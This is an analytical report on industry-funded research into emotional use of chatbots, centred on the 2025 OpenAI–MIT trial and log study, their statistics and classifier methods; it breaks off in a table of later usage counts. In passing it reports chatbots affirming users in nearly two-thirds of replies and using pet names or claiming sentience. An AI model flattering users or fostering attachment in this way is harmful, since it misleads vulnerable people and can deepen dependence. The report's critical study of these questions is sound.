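# Developer-funded research on emotional use of chatbots: evidence or reputational cover

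## What these studies are and why their sponsorship is disputed

Research on the emotional use of chatbots examines what happens to people who turn to programs such as ChatGPT for company or comfort, especially whether they grow lonelier or come to feel dependent on the program. The companies that sell the chatbots run some of these studies and fund others. They also hold the conversation records, which outside researchers rarely see.

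The central case is a pair of studies that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab released together on 21 March 2025. OpenAI analysed its users' conversations for the first study, and the two institutions ran a four-week experiment with 981 people for the second. Heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence in both studies, and in the experiment they also ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people.

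Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, a newsletter column on the two studies, said OpenAI "deserves real credit" for investing in the research and publishing it openly. Others distrust the industry's role in such research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that the firms that might face regulation over social media, search engines and AI also control the data regulators would need, and fund much of the research. Readers of the OpenAI–MIT results therefore have to decide how far to trust a company's research on its own product.

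### What the studies measure

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the report on OpenAI's conversation analysis, defines affective use as engagement with a chatbot for emotional purposes, such as seeking support, regulating one's mood or expressing oneself. Chat logs don't directly show a user's motives, so the researchers counted affective cues, meaning signs of emotional content in a single message or exchange. Examples include a user thanking the chatbot for being there and a chatbot calling the user "sweetie". The difference matters because, as Phang and colleagues warn, a chatbot with a gushing manner will produce cues whether or not its user came for affection.

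The researchers relied on questionnaires for the other outcomes. The experiment used four, and its report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), includes all the items in full.

| Outcome | Meaning | Questionnaire | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | The feeling of being isolated, whatever one's actual contacts | UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8), eight items, scored 1 to 4 | "I lack companionship." |
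| Socialisation | Contact with family and friends, and the support they offer | Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6), six items, scored 0 to 5 | How many friends one has seen or heard from in the past week |
| Emotional dependence | Felt need for the chatbot and distress at being without it | "Craving" part of the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), five items, scored 1 to 5 | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." |
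| Problematic use | Compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS), eleven items, scored 1 to 5 | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success." |

The first two scales complement each other, since a person with many social contacts can still feel alone. The last two need more care. Psychologists designed the ADS-9 to measure dependence on other people, and Fang and colleagues replaced the partner with "the chatbot". This produced some odd statements, including one about feeling empty when the chatbot "distances itself". They also used only the part of the scale that concerns craving, whereas the full concept, as Phang and colleagues describe it, also includes loss of autonomy and self-deception.

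The PCUS partly measures the same things researchers want to relate to it. One item is about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to a definition of affective use. Two others are about spending more and more time, or too much time, on the chatbot. Some association between heavy use and "problematic" use is therefore built into the questionnaire.

A high score for emotional dependence or problematic use is not a diagnosis. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The review found too little evidence to show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In the OpenAI–MIT experiment, few participants scored near the top of the scales. After a week of use, the average was 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20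 for problematic use, where 1 means disagreement with every statement.

### Trials, logs, classifiers and preregistration

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in age, temperament and circumstances, so researchers can attribute a difference at the end to the treatment. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of chatbot and conversation type. The three forms of ChatGPT were text, a neutral voice and a more expressive "engaging" voice, and the conversations were personal, non-personal or about whatever the participant liked.

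Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day but chose how much longer to talk. The result that drew most attention, that heavier users fared worse, is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Long sessions may make people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the outset, which partly addresses the second possibility but cannot rule it out. Jason Phang of OpenAI also told Platformer that the findings were correlations from a preliminary study.

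In an observational study, such as OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations, researchers record what people do of their own accord, without assigning them to groups. This method captures natural behaviour on a scale that no trial can match, but it is poor at finding causes. When a user's conversations grew more emotional over the months, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged this or something had happened in the user's life.

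Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to label more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier gave a language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT, one of 25 written questions, such as whether the chatbot's message contained a pet name, and the model had to answer yes, no or unsure. No human read the users' conversations, which protected privacy but also meant that no human checked the labels against them. The team had tested each classifier beforehand on a small set of internal examples. Phang and colleagues report roughly 36 million classifications, several per conversation, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". The larger figure is probably also a count of classifications rather than conversations.

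Preregistration is a public, dated record of hypotheses and methods that researchers file before they analyse their data. It makes it harder for them to search the results for something striking and then present it as what they set out to find. Fang and colleagues registered two questions, one comparing voice with text and the other comparing personal conversations with other kinds. Neither concerns the amount of use, so the team had not committed in advance to testing for its best-known finding. A registration also binds researchers only from its date onwards, and OpenAI and MIT had already run a pilot with about 100 people. According to Phang and colleagues, the pilot was largely meant to fix technical problems and improve the instructions and questionnaires. This is ordinary good practice, but readers have to rely on the team's account of what it learned.

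### How far the developer is involved

Company involvement in these studies varies too much for the single label "industry-funded". It is greatest when a company analyses its own logs, as OpenAI did for the conversation study. OpenAI's staff built the classifiers and carried out the analysis, while the MIT researchers advised on the wording of the user survey. This is a developer-run study, meaning that the company that makes the chatbot controls the data or the analysis.

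When a developer runs a study jointly with a university, the two share control. Seven of the trial's eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT accounts set up for each of the nine conditions, and its staff removed personal details from the text and audio before handing the data to MIT. OpenAI credited the trial to the MIT team in its announcement, but according to the statement of contributions in Phang and colleagues, both institutions collaborated closely on the trial's design, running and analysis.

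In this report, developer-sponsored studies are those by outside researchers who rely on a developer's money, accounts, tools or data. One example is a Stanford team's study of 19 chat logs, many of which showed signs of delusional thinking. According to Newsbeast's *Η σκοτεινή πλευρά της ΑΙ*, a Greek news report from March 2026, OpenAI and Google gave the team limited access to tools, OpenAI also provided funding, and neither company was otherwise involved.

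A developer can also fund a researcher's other work without funding the study in question. Two contributors to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports of harm, declare that they hold OpenAI funding for other mental health research and that the company had no role in this work. The same statement discloses that a third author heads the Human Line Project, whose survey supplied the reports. A conflict of interest, in which someone stands to gain or lose by a result, does not always favour the developer.

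*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) had both public and company funding. A fund of the UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the simulated conversations, and Microsoft AI paid for the human ratings. One author is an employee and shareholder of Microsoft, which sells the Copilot assistant.

Research at the other extreme needs nothing from a developer. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users and had some of them give up AI assistants for two weeks. All six authors work at universities, and the design requires no special accounts or company logs. Even so, one of the six, Lujain Ibrahim, wrote a 2024 paper with Lama Ahmad, an OpenAI author on the trial by Fang and colleagues. The trial's reference list includes that paper.

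A joint paper is not evidence of bias, but metascientists, who study how science works, have begun to count such connections. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) counts past collaboration as an industry tie, along with funding and employment. It found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties that could have been disclosed, and that most of these ties were not. The same proportion cannot be assumed for chatbot research, but the finding suggests that papers declaring no industry ties may still have them.

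### Credit or cover

One argument for developer-funded research is that developers can see far more of their users' behaviour than outsiders can. OpenAI ran its classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. According to Newsbeast, the Stanford team had to collect its 19 logs from consenting users because AI companies do not usually share such data. Hardly anyone other than the developers can study affective use on their platforms at scale. Developers can also change the product for an experiment, as OpenAI did when it gave the voice two personalities. Trials also cost money, and the people who finished this one received $100 each, or about $98,000 in total.

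On this view, the results count in the company's favor. A link between heavy use and loneliness is unwelcome to the company that publishes it, and such findings usually deserve some extra belief. By contrast, the public learned of Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenage mental health through documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta has since done far less of this self-critical work, according to Platformer, whose author discloses that his partner works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* offered milder praise, calling the two institutions "right to want to understand" what talking to machines does to people. The praise also reflects a practical worry that if critics treat every such publication as public relations, the next company will have a reason to keep its results to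 itself.

Sceptics point out that the company chooses the question, the data and the timing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that firms can distort the scientific record without faking anything, through selective publication, which means releasing some results and withholding others depending on what they show. Backing academics also helps, because a university's name makes the work look more legitimate while the firm keeps some say over what gets studied. Nothing in the published record shows that OpenAI withheld an unwelcome result, but sceptics object that nobody outside the company can know whether it did.

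The March 2025 announcement gives some support to the view that this research serves as reputational cover. OpenAI and MIT wrote it together, and the first finding they list is that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. The link between long daily use and worse outcomes gets one sentence in the fifth item. OpenAI's version ends with a passage about its aim to "lead on the determination of responsible AI standards". MIT Media Lab's version, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, is nearly identical but omits that passage.

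Still, research that improves a company's reputation is not necessarily reputational cover. Reputational cover means using research to appear responsible or deflect scrutiny without accepting checks or changing the product, so identifying it requires evidence of what the company did afterwards. A study can provide both sound evidence and useful publicity, since random assignment balances the groups regardless of who pays. Researchers also do not always agree with the company that funds them. The Stanford team, funded by OpenAI, reported that chatbots affirmed users in nearly two-thirds of their replies, and OpenAI responded that the cases were few and unrepresentative.

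Sponsorship is hardest to rule out as an influence on the choice of what to compare. All nine groups in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can show whether one version left people lonelier than another but not whether they would have been better off without it. Fang and colleagues list the lack of a group that didn't use ChatGPT first among their limitations, and Phang and colleagues say they would change this if they ran the study again. The omission may have been just an oversight or a way to keep the design manageable, but it also spared OpenAI the comparison that could have embarrassed it most.

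## The OpenAI–MIT trial of 2025: design, results and limits

Fang and colleagues preregistered their two questions, about voice and conversation topic, on AsPredicted (record 197755). In the first version of their report, from March 2025, they found that both made a small difference to how participants fared. In the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they detected no significant effects of either. Both versions report a link between heavy use and worse outcomes.

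### What the participants did

The team recruited adults fluent in English through CloudResearch, an online platform that supplies research participants from across the United States. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study and met its conditions. Their average age was 40, they were almost evenly split between women and men, and about half had full-time jobs. About 84% had typed to ChatGPT before, but 70% had never used its voice mode and 72% had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika.

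Each participant installed the ChatGPT app and signed in with an account set up for one of the nine conditions. The text groups used ordinary ChatGPT with voice switched off. For the voice groups, the researchers gave the model a short hidden instruction about its personality. They told it to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions in the engaging version, and to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and keep emotions in check in the neutral one. Half of each voice group heard a male-sounding voice and half a female-sounding one.

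Every day for 28 days, participants received an email with a link to a survey. The survey gave the personal groups a topic, such as what they were most grateful for in life, and the non-personal groups a task, such as asking for help explaining inflation to a child. The open-ended groups could talk about anything. The button to continue the survey appeared only after five minutes, and participants could change the subject or use the account at other times. They rated their mood before and after each session and completed weekly questionnaires on the four main outcomes.

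Most participants used the chatbot for about as long as the $100 payment required. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use and saw none, so the trial offers little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

The conditions also affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, users of the neutral voice 5.56 and users of the engaging voice 6.16. People who could choose any topic averaged 6.02 minutes, compared with 5.12 in the personal groups and 4.92 in the non-personal ones. These times were estimated from the number of messages, using rules of thumb for text. The text average is below the required five minutes, perhaps because people skipped days or because the estimate misses some reading and typing time.

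### Heavier use and the four outcomes

To relate use to outcomes, the researchers fitted a regression for each questionnaire:

*final score = constant + a × starting score + b × daily use + voice + topic + age + gender*

The key number, *b*, is the expected difference in final score between two people who started at the same level, were in the same kind of group and were alike in age and gender, but differed in daily use by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average). The confidence intervals that Fang and colleagues report for the time differences between text and voice imply that one standard deviation of use was roughly 2.6 minutes a day.

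All four associations were unfavourable, and the researchers reported each as highly significant. The table compares each one with the spread of baseline scores and with participants' answers.

| Outcome | Difference per standard deviation of daily use | Standard deviation of first scores | Difference in standard deviations | What this means in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | +0.03 | 0.77 | 0.04 | A quarter of a step on one of eight items |
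| Socialisation (0 to 5) | −0.05 | 0.92 | 0.05 | About a third of a step on one of six items |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.14 | Half a step on one of five items |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | +0.04 | 0.35 | 0.11 | Just under half a step on one of eleven items |

These differences are small. The difference in loneliness is equivalent to one in four of the heavier users answering "sometimes" instead of "rarely" to a single question, with all other answers unchanged.

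A small average difference can hide a larger one among the heaviest users. Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups by total use and found significant falls in socialisation, and rises in dependence and problematic use, in the highest groups. Someone who averaged 15 minutes a day would be almost four standard deviations above the mean. If the linear relationship between use and dependence held that far, their dependence score would be about 0.4 points higher than an average user's. Few participants talked to the chatbot that much, so little data supports this estimate.

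The loneliness result, which Engadget put in its headline, is the least secure of the four. Phang and colleagues do not list loneliness among the changes they saw in the highest groups. When Fang and colleagues added participants' personality traits, past chatbot use and opinions of the chatbot to the regression, the loneliness coefficient fell to 0.01, no larger than its margin of statistical error. The coefficients for socialisation, dependence and problematic use shrank little or not at all. This check may be too strict, because the researchers asked for opinions of the chatbot at the end of the study. If long use had changed those opinions and thereby made people lonelier, adjusting for the opinions would hide part of a real effect.

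Participants on the whole became slightly less lonely during the study. In a second model, which used every weekly score, loneliness fell by 0.02 points a week, or about 0.08 points over four weeks. That is more than twice the difference in loneliness associated with one standard deviation of use. Participants also socialised less, by a similar amount. Because every group used ChatGPT, the researchers could not separate any effect of the chatbot from seasonal effects, and they mention holidays as one possible cause.

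### Why the link with heavy use is not causal

Because participants chose how long to talk, whatever led them to talk longer could also have affected their answers at the end. Phang and colleagues report some self-selection of this kind, in that participants with fewer social contacts at the start went on to use the chatbot more. The correlation was weak, at −0.09 on a scale where 0 is no relationship and −1 or 1 is a perfect one. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a longer study, which followed adults in four countries for 12 months and found that loneliness may lead people to chatbots as well as follow from using them.

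Adjusting for starting scores helps, but imperfectly, for the same reason that changes in scores can mislead. Phang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three correlations from their data. People who started with fewer contacts tended to improve, while the most sociable people tended to decline (−0.069). This happened even though people who started with fewer contacts talked to the chatbot longer (−0.09) and longer use went with a decline in socialisation (−0.217).

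The likely explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. A person's score can fluctuate for passing reasons, such as a family visit in the week of the survey. A fluctuation that raises the first score also makes a later fall more likely, so starting scores and changes will be negatively correlated even if nobody's usual level has moved. In the trial, the correlation was negative for all four outcomes. A later fall in reported dependence among people who started high is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot helped them.

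Because of the same fluctuations, a single starting score is an imperfect measure of how sociable someone usually is. Two people with the same score may differ in how sociable they usually are, and the less sociable one will tend to talk to the chatbot more. Adjusting for starting scores therefore removes only part of the initial difference between heavy and light users, and the rest looks like an effect of use.

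The initial difference in socialisation was about 0.08 points per standard deviation of use (0.09 × 0.92). The coefficient linking starting to final scores was 0.87, which suggests that perhaps 13% of this difference remained after adjusting for starting scores. That is about 0.01 points, or roughly a fifth of the observed 0.05. Imperfect measurement at the start therefore probably can't explain the whole association, though events during the month might.

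The researchers' wording is more careful in some places than in others. In the abstract of the first version, Fang and colleagues write that higher use "correlated with" worse outcomes, but in the heading of the corresponding section they write that daily use "impacts" loneliness and socialisation. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the institute's copy of the joint announcement, describes the trial as designed to find "causal insights" into platform features and types of usage. That description fits the assigned voices and topics, but not the minutes of use.

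### Voices, topics and the problem of equal time

The March 2025 version reported the following differences for voice and topic, which were randomly assigned and so do allow conclusions about causes. Each estimate compares people with the same daily use, and a dagger marks those the researchers considered significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal compared with open-ended | Non-personal compared with open-ended |
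|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04† | −0.03† | +0.03† | +0.02 |
| Socialisation | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07† | −0.11† | −0.06† | +0.02 |
| Problematic use | −0.03† | −0.04† | −0.03† | +0.01 |

On these figures, both voices looked slightly better than text. People who had personal conversations ended up a little lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot.

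Fang and colleagues then tested whether these differences varied with the amount of use by adding interaction terms to the regression, which let the slope between use and each outcome differ by group. Among text users, each additional standard deviation of use was associated with a socialisation score 0.04 points lower. Among users of the neutral voice, the score was 0.09 points lower, and problematic use also rose about twice as steeply as among text users. The engaging voice showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that an emotionally distant chatbot may not meet the needs of people who want support.

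Results also varied by conversation topic. Socialisation fell by 0.08 points per standard deviation of use in the open-ended groups and by 0.03 in the non-personal groups, while dependence rose more steeply with use in the non-personal groups. The discussion section of the same version links long non-personal conversations to lower socialisation, which fits poorly with the smaller decline in those groups.

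All of these estimates depend on comparing people with equal daily use, which weakens the randomised comparison. Random assignment makes whole groups comparable, but not the subsets of each group who talked for the same length of time, because the voices changed how long people talked. Six minutes a day was typical for someone with the engaging voice but unusually long for a text user.

Across the trial, people who talked unusually long had worse outcomes. The equal-time comparison therefore compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, so text can appear worse even if the two forms of ChatGPT have identical effects. Statisticians advise against adjusting for anything the treatment may have changed, unless the analysis also accounts for whatever else affects it. The objection is stronger here because the researchers estimated time differently for text and voice.

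Fang and colleagues' published results allow a rough estimate of the simpler comparison, which includes any effect of talking longer. In an ordinary regression, the total effect of a voice is its effect at equal time plus the coefficient for time multiplied by the extra time people spent with that voice. The engaging voice added 1.81 minutes, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Its total effect on dependence is therefore −0.11 + (0.7 × 0.10), or about −0.04. By the same calculation, the advantage in loneliness shrinks from −0.03 to −0.01, and the small gain in socialisation disappears. Most of the engaging voice's apparent benefit came from adjusting for the extra time people spent talking to it.

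The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week of treatment, because they wanted answers from people who had used the assigned chatbot. Any dependence that developed in those seven days became part of the baseline, and the regression then adjusted it away. Fang and colleagues also found that people with high initial dependence later scored lower with the engaging voice than with text, and took this as a sign that the voice could mitigate dependence. This pattern is hard to interpret because the initial scores may already reflect the voice's effect. The researchers could have measured most participants earlier, since 84% had used ChatGPT before the trial.

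The voice and text chatbots also differed in personality. Both voices followed instructions about personality, while the text groups used ChatGPT's default, and no group heard a voice with that default. By an automated count, the text chatbot responded empathetically in an average of 47% of its messages, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. A difference between the text and neutral-voice groups could therefore come from speech, the chatbot's colder manner or both. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate tone and expressiveness from what the chatbot said.

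### Dropout, typing and other limits

The results cover 981 people, 39% of those who enrolled. Some left the trial, and the researchers excluded others under a long list of rules. They excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row in any week, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, did not return the main surveys within 72 hours or did not keep to the assigned mode of text or voice.

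These rules ensured that the remaining participants had used the chatbot roughly as intended, but they also made inclusion in the analysis depend on behaviour during the trial. The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers follow up all participants and compare the groups as assigned, whether or not people followed the instructions. Without it, the direction of any error is uncertain. People upset by the chatbot may have left, which would make it look safer. If bored people left instead, those who remained would be unusually attached to it.

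Dropout was probably not drastically uneven across the nine groups. The researchers spread participants evenly, so each group began with about 282 people. Phang and colleagues report that the groups ended with an average of 109 and a minimum of 99, so even the smallest kept about 35% of its members. The groups could still have lost different kinds of people, because two of the rules worked differently for text and voice. The ten-message minimum was probably harder for text users to meet because, as the researchers point out, they often put several questions into one message. Only people in the voice groups could easily break the rule about keeping to the assigned mode, because the text accounts had no voice function.

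Voice users could type because ChatGPT offered no way to switch text off. Some of them may have spent part of the month using the text chatbot, which would blur the contrast between the groups. The exclusion rule limited this problem, but it removed people for something they did after they were assigned to a group.

Fang and colleagues list further limits. They did not record where or when people used ChatGPT, and they suspect that typing is more private than speaking, which might explain why text users disclosed more about themselves. Their participants came from the United States and used ChatGPT with OpenAI's safety measures, so people elsewhere and users of companion apps may respond differently.

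Phang and colleagues add that four weeks may be too short for changes in well-being to show. They also expect that assigning topics and voices reduced emotional use, since people normally choose such conversations for themselves. If they are right, the trial may understate the effects on people who seek out a chatbot for comfort. All participants could use ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, and the researchers suggest that a future trial could require or forbid such personalisation.

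### The standard errors and the revised report

Another weakness of the March 2025 version is that its regression tables are inconsistent about the number of observations. Fang and colleagues list 981 observations and estimate nine coefficients for each outcome. That should leave 972 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating the error. They report 4,896, which is 981 × 5 − 9. The F statistics in the same tables, which measure how well each model fits as a whole, are also correct only if there were about 4,900 observations.

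The most likely explanation is that the data file had five rows per participant, one for each survey from week 0 to week 4, and the software treated each row as a different person. Repeating everyone's final score five times leaves the coefficients unchanged but makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, and a coefficient must generally be about twice its standard error to count as significant.

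The associations with heavy use remain statistically significant when the standard errors are multiplied by 2.2. The loneliness coefficient is 0.034, and its standard error rises from 0.006 to about 0.013. The other three associations are stronger relative to their standard errors, and the association with dependence is the strongest.

Most of the differences between conditions would not remain significant, including all the effects of the neutral voice and of personal conversation, and the steeper fall in socialisation among heavy users of the neutral voice. The engaging voice would still be associated with lower dependence, and its association with problematic use would be borderline. Both estimates, however, rely on the equal-time comparison and on a baseline taken after a week of use.

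The second model in the March 2025 version had already given similar results. This mixed-effects model uses all the weekly scores and allows for several of them coming from the same person. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes with this model. The associations with heavy use were significant but sometimes smaller. The association between heavy use and dependence, for example, was 0.03, compared with 0.10 from the other model on the same data. Part of that gap may arise because the mixed-effects model averages over the weeks, which would shrink a difference that grows towards the end.

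In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report that they detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions. The March 2025 abstract had presented voice chatbots as initially beneficial compared with text, so the revision matters for anyone who relies on early accounts of the trial. They do not explain the change in the revised abstract, but corrected standard errors would lead to much the same conclusion. They also report that people who "voluntarily used the chatbot more" had consistently worse outcomes in every condition. The Media Lab's page for the revised report lists no journal or conference. In the first version, the team thanked two colleagues for reviewing the paper and a Harvard statistician for his support, which is a less formal check than peer review.

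A non-significant result does not prove that the versions of ChatGPT are equivalent. With the larger standard error, the March 2025 estimate is compatible with the engaging voice lowering loneliness by up to about 0.10 points or raising it by up to about 0.03, compared with text. A large difference is therefore unlikely at around five minutes of use a day for a month, but the estimate does not rule one out for longer daily use or over longer periods.

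The revised abstract still includes the finding that participants who trusted the chatbot more, or regarded it as a friend, reported more dependence and problematic use. The researchers asked about these attitudes only at the end, so trust may have led to dependence or grown out of it. In the March 2025 version, these associations came from a regression with 47 predictors for each of four outcomes, or 188 coefficients. If none of the predictors had any effect, about nine coefficients would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. The link between trust and dependence, at 0.13 with a standard error of 0.04, is stronger than most chance results would be. Fang and colleagues also describe the link between age and dependence as significant in the text, but in their table its coefficient of 0.02 is no larger than its standard error.

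## How developers count emotional use in their own chat logs

The trial included few people who spend hours with a chatbot, but OpenAI could find them in its own records. For the log study, Phang and colleagues selected the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and tracked signs of emotion in their conversations over three months. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have since published several more counts. The figures range from 0.01% to 6%, largely because the companies counted different things.

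### How OpenAI's classifiers work

Phang and colleagues call their 25 automated questions EmoClassifiersV1 and ask them in two rounds. In the first round, five top-level classifiers check a whole conversation for the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. In the second, 20 sub-classifiers look for particular cues. Twelve check the user's messages for cues such as seeking comfort or preferring the chatbot to people for emotional discussions. Six check the chatbot's messages for cues such as a claim to be sentient. The other two check for exchanges such as the user and chatbot agreeing on a title like "girlfriend".

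Each sub-classifier belongs to one or more of the five themes. The program runs a sub-classifier only if the conversation tests positive for at least one of its themes, and otherwise records a "no". A conversation about a spreadsheet formula therefore usually needs five questions instead of 25, which greatly reduces the computation needed for millions of conversations.

In the trial data, the program put the second-round questions to every message and labelled the whole conversation positive if a single message was. This rule produces more false alarms in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 200, it will mislabel about 5% of ten-message conversations and 39% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues tested a correction, which gives the chance of finding at least one flagged message among *K* messages drawn at random from the conversation:

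*adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)*

Here *N* is the number of messages checked, *m* is the number flagged, and *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One flagged message in 40 counts as a full positive without the correction, but as 0.25 with it if *K* is 10. With the correction, the heaviest users in the trial scored somewhat lower relative to the others but still showed more cues.

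For ChatGPT's ordinary users, the team gave the model each whole conversation in a single query, so this correction does not directly apply. A long transcript still contains more text that the model could misread.

The program stored the labels under an internal user number and discarded the text, so nobody can read the conversation behind a surprising label. But the trial participants had agreed to close analysis of what they wrote and said, so their 31,857 conversations would be well suited to comparing the classifiers with human readers.

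### The heaviest voice users

Each day, the researchers selected the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users speak with ChatGPT in real time. Anyone selected remained a "power user" until the study ended. A random sample of other voice users served as controls. The researchers chose voice because they expected it to encourage emotional use. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most of the classifiers were positive three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

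Voice itself may not be the cause. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users showed more affective cues. They conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

Power users triggered every classifier more often than the controls did, and ChatGPT used pet names with them more than twice as often. To see how these cues were distributed, the researchers narrowed the group to about 6,000 people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, then ranked them for each classifier by the share of their conversations that triggered it. Most people triggered most classifiers in under 1% of their conversations. Cues appeared regularly only among the tenth of people with the highest shares for each classifier, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

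Phang and colleagues take this to mean that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of affective use. The rankings support that for each cue individually. But each classifier ranks users separately, so the tenth who most often sought support may not be the tenth who most often heard pet names. The proportion of people with at least one such habit could be well above a tenth. A low rate can also hide repeated use, since someone who seeks comfort in 0.5% of 500 conversations has done so two or three times.

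For users active on at least 14 days, roughly the upper half of the group, the team also fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of positive conversations. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users showed more cues over time. The downward slopes are not very reassuring, because people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If such days tend to be emotional, regression to the mean could explain the decline. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that enrolling people this way may bias the results.

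In mid-November 2024, OpenAI also offered both groups a short survey and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups answered similarly, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to expect distress if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. OpenAI showed the survey only on the ChatGPT website, although it had first offered Advanced Voice Mode only on phones. People who talked to ChatGPT on their phones and never opened the website could not reply, and they may include some of the most attached users.

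The survey also provided a partial check on the classifiers. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the top-level classifiers more often, expressed more affection and sought more support. The classifiers therefore detect some emotional use, but this correlation does not show what proportion of emotional conversations they find.

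### What the classifiers can miss

Phang and colleagues do not report how often the classifiers were right in their internal tests. Errors matter more than usual because a cue has to pass both rounds.

If users seek emotional support in 1,000 conversations and the first round detects 70% of them, 700 go on to the second. If the second detects 80% of those, 560 receive the label. Two fairly good classifiers together miss 44% of the cases, and a true rate of 5% would appear as 2.8%. These percentages are invented, but detection rates multiply this way in any two-stage design.

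The second round also removes false alarms. If each round wrongly passes 5% of unrelated conversations, and the errors are independent, only 0.25% get through both. The final count will then be too low for a fairly common cue, but if a cue occurs in only one conversation in 1,000, the false alarms would outnumber the real cases.

The first round may also miss certain kinds of conversation. Its themes mostly concern distress or unhealthy use. A contented user who banters with a chatbot that says "honey" might trigger none of them, and the program would record that no pet name occurred. The model also has instructions to ignore the content of any fictional story the user wants help writing. This is sensible for novelists' conversations, but it could exclude those of people who conduct their relationship with a chatbot as a story.

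The comparison between the survey and the classifiers also left out users whose conversations were not mostly in English. Of the 1,743 power users who answered the survey, only around 400 remained. If the language rule explains the whole drop, it removed more than three-quarters of them, so most of the heaviest voice users may have been speaking other languages. The study has no results on how emotional those conversations were.

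In their announcement, OpenAI and MIT described emotional engagement as "rare in real-world usage" without giving a percentage. The researchers looked mainly at voice users, especially the heaviest, so a random sample of all English conversations would probably have contained fewer emotional cues, which gives the description some support. OpenAI has published the classifiers' questions, along with a second set of 53 that the team used only on the trial data. Outsiders can therefore test the classifiers, but they cannot repeat the count without access to the logs.

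### Later counts by OpenAI and Anthropic

Later publications do give percentages. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) sampled about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025 and labelled 131,484 of them affective. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 1.1 million messages by topic. Three of its seven authors worked only at OpenAI, and the others were affiliated with Harvard or Duke University.

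OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis or unhealthy attachment in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the chatbot will distort a person's beliefs, values or actions.

| Source | What counted as a case | Unit | Share |
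|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role play | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Companionship or role play only | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
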